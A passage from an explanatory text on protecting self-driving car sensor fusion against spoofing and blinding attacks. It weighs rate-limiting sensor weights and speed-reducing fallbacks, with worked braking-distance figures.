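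A minimum weight also does nothing about a near tie in the camera's own probabilities, which can let a mistaken radar decide the result.

### Slow changes and slow driving

A designer can also limit how fast a sensor's weight changes. Suppose a system updates ten times a second and moves the weight 5% of the way to its target each time. If an attack lowers the camera's target from 0.9 to 0.1, the actual weight is still 0.72 after half a second and takes about 1.4 seconds to reach 0.5. This limit would defeat a brief flash of light but would do little against an attacker who follows the car, as in FusionRipper, where successful attacks took up to 30 seconds on average.

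The delay is just as long when the camera really has failed. At 90 kilometres per hour, a car travels 34 metres while a blinded camera still has more than half the weight. Recovery is also slow, so a camera that lost its weight for a few seconds would need more time to regain it after the disturbance ended. The designer could make the weight fall slowly and recover quickly, but a flickering fault might then keep restoring a bad sensor's weight.

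With a cautious fallback, the car slows down whenever a key stream loses most of its weight, so it doesn't have to decide whether the sensor is honest. Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention reducing speed in fog as an example of such caution. With a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 16 metres from 50 kilometres per hour and 6 metres from 30. A radar that recognises a pedestrian only at short range may be good enough at the lower speed.

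Slowing down when a sensor loses weight is the only measure here that has little downside when the sensor really is faulty, since a car with a failed camera should slow down anyway. In ordinary driving, though, a car that slows for every patch of glare will annoy its passengers and may surprise the driver behind. An attacker can also trigger the slowdown on purpose, but would gain less from it if the car slowed in proportion to the lost weight instead of making an emergency stop.

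The fallback should respond to the loss of an individual sensor stream as well as to the fused uncertainty, which understated the error in the earlier GPS example. The manoeuvre must also avoid relying on the source that gained weight when the honest sensor was discounted. A car that pulls over by following a spoofed GPS position may drive off the road. If it instead brakes in its lane, using inertial data for the first few seconds, it at least does not steer towards the attacker's target.
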